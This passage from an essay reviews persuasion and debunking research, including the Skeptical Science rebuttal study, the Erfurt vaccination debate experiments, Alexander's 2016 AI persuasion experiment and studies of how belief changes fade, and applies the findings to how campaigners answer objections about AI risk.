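About a third of participants began on the inaccurate half of the scale, and 7.2% of them, roughly 150 people, moved to the accurate half. Cook and colleagues don't report how many moved the other way, but a move by just 3.6% of those who began on the accurate half would cancel the gain. The 7.2% also leaves out everyone who quit before the second question. If none of them changed their minds, and people with inaccurate beliefs were as likely to finish as everyone else, the share who switched would be about 3%.

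All six authors belong to the Skeptical Science team, so they had an interest in finding that the rebuttals work. But they published the fall in agreement with facts and called it "unwelcome", which is a reason to trust their reporting. The study gives little evidence that spending a minute on a written rebuttal changes many minds, though it can't rule out a modest effect on people who read the whole page carefully.

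### What the better rebuttals had in common

Cook and colleagues ranked the 20 rebuttals with the most participants and examined the best three and the worst three. They looked for two features that psychologists recommend. The first is a replacement fact, which explains at least as much as the myth did and so gives readers something to believe in its place. The second is a fallacy explanation, which shows how the myth misleads, for example by cherry-picking data.

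| Myth | Result | Replacement fact | Explicit explanation of the fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate impacts are not bad | Best | Clear and repeated | No |
| Changes in the Earth's reflectivity cause climate change | Second best | Present but not prominent | No |
| The greenhouse effect is saturated | Third best | Only implied | No |
| CO2 was higher in the past (intermediate version) | Third worst | No | No |
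| The climate is cooling | Second worst | Little more than "it's warming" | Yes |
| CO2 was higher in the past (basic version) | Worst | No | No |

The better rebuttals did more to supply a replacement fact. The table doesn't support explaining fallacies, since the only page that explicitly did so was among the worst. Cook and colleagues still recommend adding such explanations to the site, mainly because of earlier experiments. *EGU2026* (BaerbelW, 2026), a summary by one of the study's authors, reports that the best rebuttals frequently identified the fallacy, but this contradicts the paper's detailed descriptions.

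BaerbelW calls the comparison "a bit of a guessing game", because the survey didn't ask people why they had answered as they did. The samples were also small. A rebuttal needed only 50 participants to qualify for the ranking, or about 25 for each kind of statement, and among 20 such pages some will look good or bad by chance. The researchers found no significant relationship between a rebuttal's readability and the change in accuracy.

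The idea of a replacement fact is still useful for judging replies about AI. PauseAI answers the claim that progress is slow by saying it has been rapid, which is close to answering "it's cooling" with "it's warming". A reply with a replacement fact might cite how much AI scores on the FrontierMath test rose in 2026. Someone who had heard that progress had stalled would then know a specific fact that doesn't fit that claim.

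### Replying with facts, exposing tricks, or staying silent

Randomised experiments on vaccination provide better evidence that replies work. Two researchers at the University of Erfurt ran six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States, five about vaccination and one about action against climate change. All participants heard or read statements from a speaker who rejected the science, and the researchers randomly varied what came next.

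In one script, the speaker argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. Some participants then got a reply with facts about the vaccine, for example that official laboratories test every batch. Others got a reply that exposed the speaker's technique, which was to demand the impossible, since no medical product is completely safe. A third group got both replies, and a fourth got none.

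Participants reported their attitudes and intentions before and after the debate. The table compares how much the groups changed, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect on attitudes | Effect on intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, compared with silence | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Replies with facts, compared with no facts | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Replies that expose the technique, compared with not exposing it | 0.31 | 0.31 |
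| Both together, compared with only one | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

Replying with facts and exposing the technique behind an objection worked about equally well, and the experiments didn't clearly show that combining them was better. In the largest experiment, with 921 people, the combination did no better than one kind of reply alone. A campaigner with 30 seconds to answer can therefore use whichever she is better at.

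The replies usually offset only part of the debate's effect. In five of the six experiments, people tended to view the scientific position less favourably after the debate than before, even when somebody replied. The researchers advise defenders of the science to take part if the debate will happen anyway, but to refuse if that would get it cancelled. A campaigner on AI risk faces the same choice when she decides whether to debate a sceptic, or whether to raise an objection herself.

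Replies helped American conservatives more than liberals, but the sceptical speaker had also swayed conservatives more when nobody replied, so a reply had more influence to reverse. Compared with silence, each kind of reply improved attitudes and intentions by about 14 to 15 points on a 100-point scale among conservatives, and by about 5 to 7 points among liberals. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, but it is evidence against the fear that correcting a hostile audience makes its views more extreme.

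These experiments come close to the comparison missing from research on AI risk, between people given an objection with an answer and people given the objection alone. A similar trial on AI would be affordable, because about 175 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The Erfurt researchers measured attitudes and intentions straight after the debate, so their results don't show whether anyone later got vaccinated.

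Pointing out a misleading technique is riskier in an argument about AI. A campaigner could tell someone who lists failed predictions of AGI that they have picked only the failures. But ControlAI's list of experts who wrongly doubted new technologies is also selective, and a listener who has just learned to spot selective evidence may notice this too.

### Whether to raise an objection at all

The Erfurt participants all heard the objection, but campaigners who write an article or give a talk must decide whether to mention objections their audience might not think of. Psychologists have studied this choice for decades by comparing one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with two-sided messages, which mention them.

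Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) tested 17 messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness* and got consistent results. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were the most persuasive, followed by messages that ignored the objection, and then by messages that raised it without refuting it.

A later meta-analysis by O'Keefe found the same order. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that refuting an objection was more persuasive than ignoring it, with a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Mentioning an objection without refuting it was less persuasive than ignoring it, with a correlation of −0.05 across 65 other comparisons.

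These effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, and −0.05 to about −0.10. If p(doom) responded similarly and had a standard deviation of 25 points, mentioning an objection and answering it would leave readers' p(doom) about 4 points higher than not mentioning it, and mentioning it without answering it would leave their p(doom) 2.5 points lower. Both figures are probably too large for AI risk, since reading a whole argument raised p(doom) by only 1.3 points in AI Impacts' poll.

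The direction of the effect matters more than its size. It fits AI Impacts' first round, in which p(doom) fell after people read arguments with unanswered counterarguments. It also suggests that campaigners usually gain by raising an objection and answering it, even if some of their audience hadn't thought of it. This may be because people think of their own objections and are more impressed by a speaker who answers them.

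O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) pooled all 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants, and found a correlation of −0.002. This average was close to zero because the benefit of answering objections cancelled out the harm of mentioning them without answering them.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also reanalysed research on 29 other choices that writers make. For each, they estimated the average effect and the range that should contain the results of 95% of similar new studies. The table gives the choices most relevant to a rebuttal. A positive number means the named option was more persuasive.

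| Choice | Studies | Average correlation | Range for new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence instead of less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Spelling out the argument | 18 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Stating the conclusion | 17 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Mentioning the other side | 107 | −0.002 | −0.28 to 0.27 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, including most of those in the table, the range runs from negative to positive, so advice that is right on average will sometimes be wrong for a particular message. Adding evidence is one of the two exceptions, consistent with the experiments on chatbots. PauseAI's reply on timelines gives no figures, and adding two or three would be a safer improvement than most.

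### Order, repetition and warnings in advance

Most lists of rebuttals print the objection as a heading with the answer underneath. Some psychologists have argued that the fact should come first, so that it frames what follows. Others have recommended leaving the myth out, because people tend to believe claims that sound familiar.

*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments comparing correction formats. In one, 588 Americans read an article in which contrarian scientists disputed the human role in climate change. They then read a correction that started with the myth, started with the fact, or gave only the facts. The groups' average scores for accurate beliefs were 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50 out of 5, respectively, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

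The order did affect one answer. People who read the myth first estimated that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, compared with 89% and 88% in the other groups. The correction gave the figure as 97%. Swire-Thompson and colleagues warn that a single question may be unreliable, and they conclude from all four experiments that format makes little difference as long as the correction includes the key elements. They think fact-checkers should worry more about reaching the people who hold the false belief. For campaigners on AI risk, that would mean spending less time on format and more on reaching people who think AGI is centuries away.

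Repeating an objection also seems fairly safe. The fear that it backfires comes largely from an unpublished study of a flyer about flu vaccine myths, in which people misremembered many of the myths as facts half an hour later. But in a later study, the same flyer reduced misconceptions more than a version with only the facts did.

The risk that a correction spreads a false claim should be greatest among people who have never heard the claim. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people. They used obscure claims and corrected the false ones with little more than the word "FALSE". A week later, people who had seen only the corrections generally held no stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen the claims.

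This result is reassuring for someone who publishes a list of objections, but those claims were trivia, which few people have a reason to want to be true. An objection to AI risk is an argument, and people may keep believing it because it is comforting or partly right. A campaigner also can't honestly label the claim that AGI is decades away "FALSE".

An alternative to rebuttal is to warn people about misleading arguments before they encounter them, which psychologists call inoculation. Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news. But in a trial across 12 countries, it did not raise people's belief in climate change. Learning to spot unreliable news may not do much to change broad beliefs, such as whether the climate is changing or AI is dangerous.

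### How far the comparison with AI goes

The largest effects in this field come from experiments unlike the situation campaigners face. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, put the effect of corrections at 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, at least twice as large as any effect in the Erfurt experiments. But the experiments it covered presented the misinformation as well as the correction, so participants may have believed it only briefly. Corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation, as sceptics who have argued for years that AGI is far off may have done.

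Opinions about AI may be less settled than opinions about climate change, and so easier to change. Most visitors to Skeptical Science already had strong views on climate change, one way or the other. Views on AI's energy use seem less fixed, judging by how far they moved in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment.

The main difference is that a campaigner correcting a climate myth can cite established findings and the agreement of 97% of climate scientists, while expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. The most accurate replacement for "AGI is decades away" may therefore be "nobody knows, and it could be much sooner", which gives readers a less definite belief to adopt than a fact about the sun or the atmosphere.

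A test of rebuttals about AI risk would also be harder to score, because most objections to AI risk are predictions or depend on one. Even Cook and colleagues had this problem with their statements about climate solutions. For two of the myths, their "fact" was that humans can reduce global warming and are going to succeed, so a participant who doubted that governments would act counted as inaccurate.

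Claims about infrastructure are partly an exception, because a researcher could repeat the Skeptical Science study almost exactly with statements about current power shortages, though not with predictions about the 2030s.

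## How long a changed belief lasts

Most of the studies described so far measured people's views within minutes of the message. A campaigner who wants readers to write to a politician next month needs to know whether the change lasts that long. Follow-ups on AI risk are rare. Gates's follow-up with AI researchers had no control group, and the chatbot dialogues with a two-month follow-up were about conspiracy theories. The most useful follow-up on AI risk is from a 2016 blog experiment.

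### Five essays on a blog

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, wanted to know which essay on AI risk was best at convincing newcomers. His invitation to readers, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), told them they could stop reading if an essay didn't hold their attention. More than 3,000 people took part. As Alexander (2016) explains in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the last digit of their birth date decided what they read:

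- 0 or 1: an essay on superintelligence from the website Wait But Why
- 2 or 3: a draft of Alexander's own Superintelligence FAQ, written as questions and answers
- 4 or 5: an essay by Lyle Cantor, about a fifth as long as the others
- 6 or 7: an essay by Michael Cohen
- 8 or 9: an essay by Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation, which served as a placebo.

Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who wrote the essay they read. About 70% finished their essay, and another 22% read at least half.

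The main outcome, which he had chosen in advance, was concern about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. It rose by about 0.5 points on average. The four essays on AI risk didn't differ significantly from one another, but together they did significantly better than the placebo.

The FAQ resembles the pages of rebuttals that campaigners publish, and it was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the ordinary essays. But it was long and covered the full case for AI risk, so its result is weak evidence of how well a three-sentence reply would work.

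Alexander also asked how likely each step towards a catastrophe was, again from 1 to 10.

| Question | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Will people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Will it become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Will it become superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Would a superintelligent AI turn hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Would a hostile superintelligence defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

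The answer on timelines rose by only 0.2 points, half as much as the answer on hostility. Readers seem to have become more worried without thinking AI was much closer. But the question was a crude measure of timelines, because 2100 was 84 years away in 2016, and someone who expected human-level AI in 50 years could already have answered 10.

The scale was also imprecise, with its ends labelled only "very unlikely" and "very likely". A commenter called switchnode pointed out that an answer of 1 might mean 14% or 0.01%. Another commenter found four people who gave the highest likelihood rating to human-level AI this century, AI hostility and human defeat, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2.

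### Who the readers were and what the placebo did

Only about 2% of the participants had never heard of the debate about AI risk, so the experiment can't show how complete newcomers would react. Another 60% knew the debate fairly well. The remaining 38%, who knew only a little about it, became 0.8 points more concerned, but Alexander didn't consider this clearly different from the overall rise of 0.5.

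These readers also liked Alexander. One commenter, suntzuanime, suggested that people might be more willing to endorse a claim when the person in front of them is arguing for it, and asked whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the study. Alexander had tried to limit such demand effects by asking only about half of the participants for their views beforehand, so the rest had no earlier number to raise. The two halves changed in the same way. But participants who weren't asked beforehand could still have given high answers out of politeness.

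The placebo should have controlled for some of this, since everybody knew the survey was about AI risk. A tally by another commenter, PedroS, suggests that taking part had a large effect by itself. He found that 62–64% of the people who read about AI risk gave higher answers afterwards, as did 50% of the placebo group. Only 4–7% in each group gave lower answers. If the tally is right, much of the before-and-after rise would have happened without an essay on AI.

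The tally is hard to reconcile with Alexander's average. Across the five groups, about 61% of people's ratings rose and 5% fell. Even if every change had been only one point, average concern would have risen by about 0.55 points, and Alexander mentions some jumps of three points or more. PedroS may have counted changes on a different question, or on several combined.

The placebo wasn't entirely neutral either. One reader said it introduced her to a new reason why humans might be unable to simulate human-level intelligence. Another wondered whether the lack of a good argument in the essay he read meant good arguments were scarce. Reactions like these would lower concern in the placebo group and make the other essays look more effective than they were.

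### What remained after a month

In *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander (2016) asked the same people to answer again on 20 October, four weeks after the invitation, without rereading anything. He found that about two-thirds of the effect remained and that all four groups that had read about AI risk were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

Cantor's essay, which was the shortest, kept the least of its effect. Alexander attributed the drop to noise, and a single essay is too little evidence to reject that explanation and conclude that the effects of short texts fade faster.

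Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later date:

persistence = (treated group − control group at the follow-up) ÷ (treated group − control group straight after the message)

In a reply to a commenter, Alexander gave rounded figures: the average score rose by about 0.5 points and then fell by about 0.2, so about 60% of the rise lasted. With rounding alone, the rise could have been anything from 0.45 to 0.55 points and the fall anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the share that lasted could be anywhere from 44% to 73%. His estimate of two-thirds is within that range.

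A bigger problem is that those figures are changes in the average score, without the placebo group's change subtracted. Suppose placebo readers' scores also rose by 0.2 points at first, so the essays' true immediate effect was 0.3 points. If the placebo group's scores were still 0.2 points higher after a month, the remaining effect would be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 points, and persistence would be 33%. If they had fallen back to where they started, the remaining effect would be the full 0.3 points, and persistence would be 100%.

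Dropout adds more uncertainty, because 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. A commenter suggested that some of the missing 1,280 had found the subject too unpleasant to return to. If everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original view, the average remaining rise would be 0.3 × 2,347 ÷ 3,627 = 0.19 points, or 39% of the original rise. That assumption is pessimistic, since people also drop out for mundane reasons; one reader said he hadn't seen the second survey.

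The experiment is still good evidence that a long essay can have an effect that lasts more than a day, at least among people who already follow the subject. The evidence for the two-thirds figure is much weaker.

### Why one follow-up can't show the rate of decay

Alexander's follow-up gives one point on a curve, and very different curves pass through that point.

| Assumed pattern | Left after 4 weeks | Left after 12 weeks | Left after a year |
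|---|---|---|---|
| A third of what remains disappears every 4 weeks | 67% | 30% | 0.5% |
| The same amount disappears every 4 weeks | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| A quick early drop, then no further loss | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A campaigner who plans to publish a rebuttal a year before an election would need to know which pattern is right. Finding out takes at least two follow-ups, and preferably more.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments. In one, with 1,825 participants, some people read a message preparing them for a misleading petition, which suggests that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. They then saw the petition immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, and estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are the cause.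 The control group saw the petition without the preparation.

| When people saw the petition | Effect in standard deviations | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 0.74 | 100% |
| After 8 days | 0.38 | 52% |
| After 29 days | 0.28 | 38% |
| After 29 days, with the message repeated on day 8 | 0.48 | 64% |

About half of the effect disappeared in the first eight days, and much less disappeared in the next three weeks. If it had kept shrinking at its early rate, only about 9% would have been left on day 29. The later estimates are imprecise, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, but people usually forget what they have learned in a similar way, quickly at first and then more slowly.

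Follow-ups need large samples because the effect has shrunk by then. On the assumptions used earlier, detecting the 1.3-point rise in p(doom) from AI Impacts' poll would take about 2,100 people per group. If 60% of the rise remained, the same test would need 2,100 ÷ 0.6², or about 5,800 per group. A researcher who lost 35% of participants before the follow-up, as Alexander did, would have to start with about 9,000 per group.

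### Forgetting and reminders

In all five of their experiments, Maertens and colleagues found that people who remembered more of the message tended to keep more of its effect. Their motivation to resist misinformation mattered less. This doesn't prove that memory made the effect last, because attentive people might both remember more and take the message more seriously. But experiments with reminders support the idea.

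In one study, people watched a short video about spotting emotional manipulation, and 78% of its effect remained after 29 days. A follow-up video on day 9 that went over the technique again fully restored the effect. With a follow-up that only warned about the threat of misinformation, about 86% of the effect remained, not much better than with no reminder. This suggests that campaigners would do better to send readers the argument again than to send another warning that AI is dangerous.

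Repeating the climate message also seemed to help, but the difference between people who read it twice and people who read it once wasn't statistically significant.

A test can act as a reminder too. Maertens and colleagues think that answering questions straight after the video helped its effect last. Everyone in Alexander's experiment answered questions straight after reading, so the essays' effect may have lasted longer than it would for an ordinary reader. A researcher can avoid this by randomly assigning some people to answer only at the follow-up, as Maertens and colleagues did in the climate experiment.

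In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) showed Americans false headlines, such as the claim that Virginia receives more federal money than any other state, and then corrected them. After a week (351 people) or a month (369 people), belief in the corrected headlines had risen again, but it remained below belief in uncorrected false headlines.

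People's belief in a headline stayed low when they still recognised that it had been corrected. When they recognised the correction at first but no longer did after a month, their belief returned to about its original level. In a few cases where people never confidently recognised the correction, their belief ended up higher than before.

The wording of the correction also mattered. Some corrections repeated the false detail and labelled it false, some gave only the true detail, and some did both. Immediately afterwards, labelling the false detail worked as well as doing both, but a month later doing both worked best. Corrections that did both also took twice as long to read, which may explain part of their advantage.

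This result is another reason for campaigners to give a replacement fact and restate the objection with it. Someone who reads only that AI progress is fast may not make the connection when a friend says a month later that AI has stalled.

It may also help to let people commit to an answer before correcting them. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) had 2,683 people rate headlines and showed some of them a "true" or "false" tag before, during or after reading each one. A week later, tags shown afterwards had reduced errors by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown during reading. Tags shown beforehand had no consistent benefit. The researchers think that feedback on a guess is easier to remember. A speaker could ask her audience to guess how well AI does on a difficult maths test before giving the score.

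### Old views and new objections

People can remember a rebuttal perfectly and still go back to what they thought before. A reader might recall that AI's maths scores rose sharply in 2026, but also have years of experience with technologies that arrived late. She gives the scores the most weight while reading the rebuttal, but a month later they are only one of many things she considers.

The headline experiments show little of this, perhaps because few people have a settled view on which state gets the most federal money. Climate change is a better comparison. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) randomly varied which articles about climate change Americans read. The experiment had four waves of surveys, the last with 2,898 respondents.

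Articles about climate science immediately made beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, even among Republicans and people who rejected human-caused climate change. Both effects then faded, and people often soon returned to their original attitudes, according to George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022).

Opinion pieces that cast doubt on climate science also weakened the effects. Porter said the benefits were "all but eliminated" after people read them. The researchers chose at random who read these pieces, so they could distinguish this drop from fading over time. News stories about the parties' disagreements over climate change did not weaken the effects, so arguments against the science seem to do more damage than reports of political disagreement.

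Someone who reads a rebuttal about AI will probably meet the objection again, often argued more skilfully. Writers such as Hanania and Newport make the sceptical case at length, and a three-sentence reply from PauseAI gives readers little to answer them with. Beliefs might stay changed for longer if the reply also addressed the sceptic's likely counterarguments, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI risk.

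Reported concern can fade without any loss of belief. If part of an immediate change is a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the researchers want, that part may disappear once the message is no longer fresh. Suppose a message raises concern by 0.5 points, of which 0.2 is a demand effect, and a month later only the other 0.3 is left. Measured persistence would be 60%, even though every real change of mind had lasted.

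### Instagram ads after 229 days

The longest set of follow-ups, in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (Wertz, Babińska and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers ran silent videos of 10 to 15 seconds on Instagram, aimed at Americans who don't follow the news. They then put one-question polls in the feeds of people who had watched at least half of a video and of a control group. For three videos about climate change, they did this 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after the ads began.

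Two of the three videos were still associated with a difference. Across the four dates, the odds of correctly saying that the climate is changing much faster than in prehistoric times were 2.25 times as high among viewers as in the control group, and the odds of supporting government investment in clean energy were 3.5 times as high. The third video showed no significant effect, which the researchers attribute to a badly worded question.

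A 15-second video is unlikely to have done this for more than seven months, given that a climate message in a randomised experiment lost half of its effect in eight days. More likely, the viewers were already different before they saw the ad, and a difference of that kind would not be expected to fade. Only 28% of the accounts that the whole set of ads reached watched at least half of a video, and people who watch that much of an ad about climate change probably care about it more than people who scroll past.

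Wertz and colleagues used birth months to decide who would see the ads, but Instagram's system chose people of different ages and genders for the ads than for the control polls. The two groups of poll respondents differed significantly in age in 91% of the comparisons. The researchers had no measurements from before the ads, and Meta gave them only totals, so they couldn't adjust for such differences. They acknowledge that they cannot make strong causal claims.

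Their result for ads about election integrity is another reason for doubt, because the effect is so large. After seeing the ads, 74% of viewers called the 2020 presidential election legitimate, compared with 21% of the control group. None of the short texts or videos in the randomised experiments on AI moved opinion by close to 53 percentage points.

The method could still be useful for campaigners, because it reaches people who would never visit a page of rebuttals. To measure how long a changed belief lasts, they would need to compare everyone selected to see the ad with everyone selected not to see it, whether or not they watched it. They would also need a platform that makes the selection truly random.

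### Opinion that changes without a rebuttal

Even with perfect randomisation, the control group's beliefs may change during a long study. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of Americans who name AI when asked for the most likely causes of human extinction. The group counts "robots" or "computers" as naming AI, but not "technology". The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

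Each survey had about 300 participants from Prolific. With samples of that size, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but a rise as large as the one from 24% to 34% would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. When the figure was 24%, Otto warned that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the number means little by itself. The upward trend is more reliable than any single figure.

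The Observatory suggests that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI may have caused the latest rise. That is plausible, but the surveys can't confirm it. Whatever the cause, these people started naming AI without taking part in an experiment.

News like this can distort a follow-up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rebuttal published in December 2025 raised the share of readers who named AI from 24% to 44%, and a researcher asked again when the share among everyone else had reached 34%.

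| Group | Straight after reading | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rebuttal | 44% | 44% |
| Control group | 24% | 34% |
| Difference | 20 points | 10 points |

Measured against the control group, persistence is 10 ÷ 20 = 50%, even though the share who named AI did not fall among the people who read the rebuttal. The control group partly caught up because the news persuaded people whom the rebuttal would also have persuaded. A before-and-after study would find that the whole change had lasted.

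If the news had instead added 10 points to both groups, readers of the rebuttal would have reached 54%. The difference would still be 20 points, and persistence would be 100%. Persistence of 50% can therefore mean either that readers forgot the rebuttal or that people who hadn't read it learned from the news. A researcher should report the level in each group as well as the ratio. They should also give the dates of the surveys, since a result from a period with a lot of news may not apply when there is less.

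News can also prolong an effect. For a reader who learned in March that AI was improving quickly, reports of new results in May and July serve as reminders. The control group saw the same reports without the earlier explanation and may have found them less significant.

Even when the control group's beliefs later change by the same amount, the rebuttal has brought the change forward by some months. That could matter a great deal if a vote on an AI law falls within those months, but very little if no decision is due until later.
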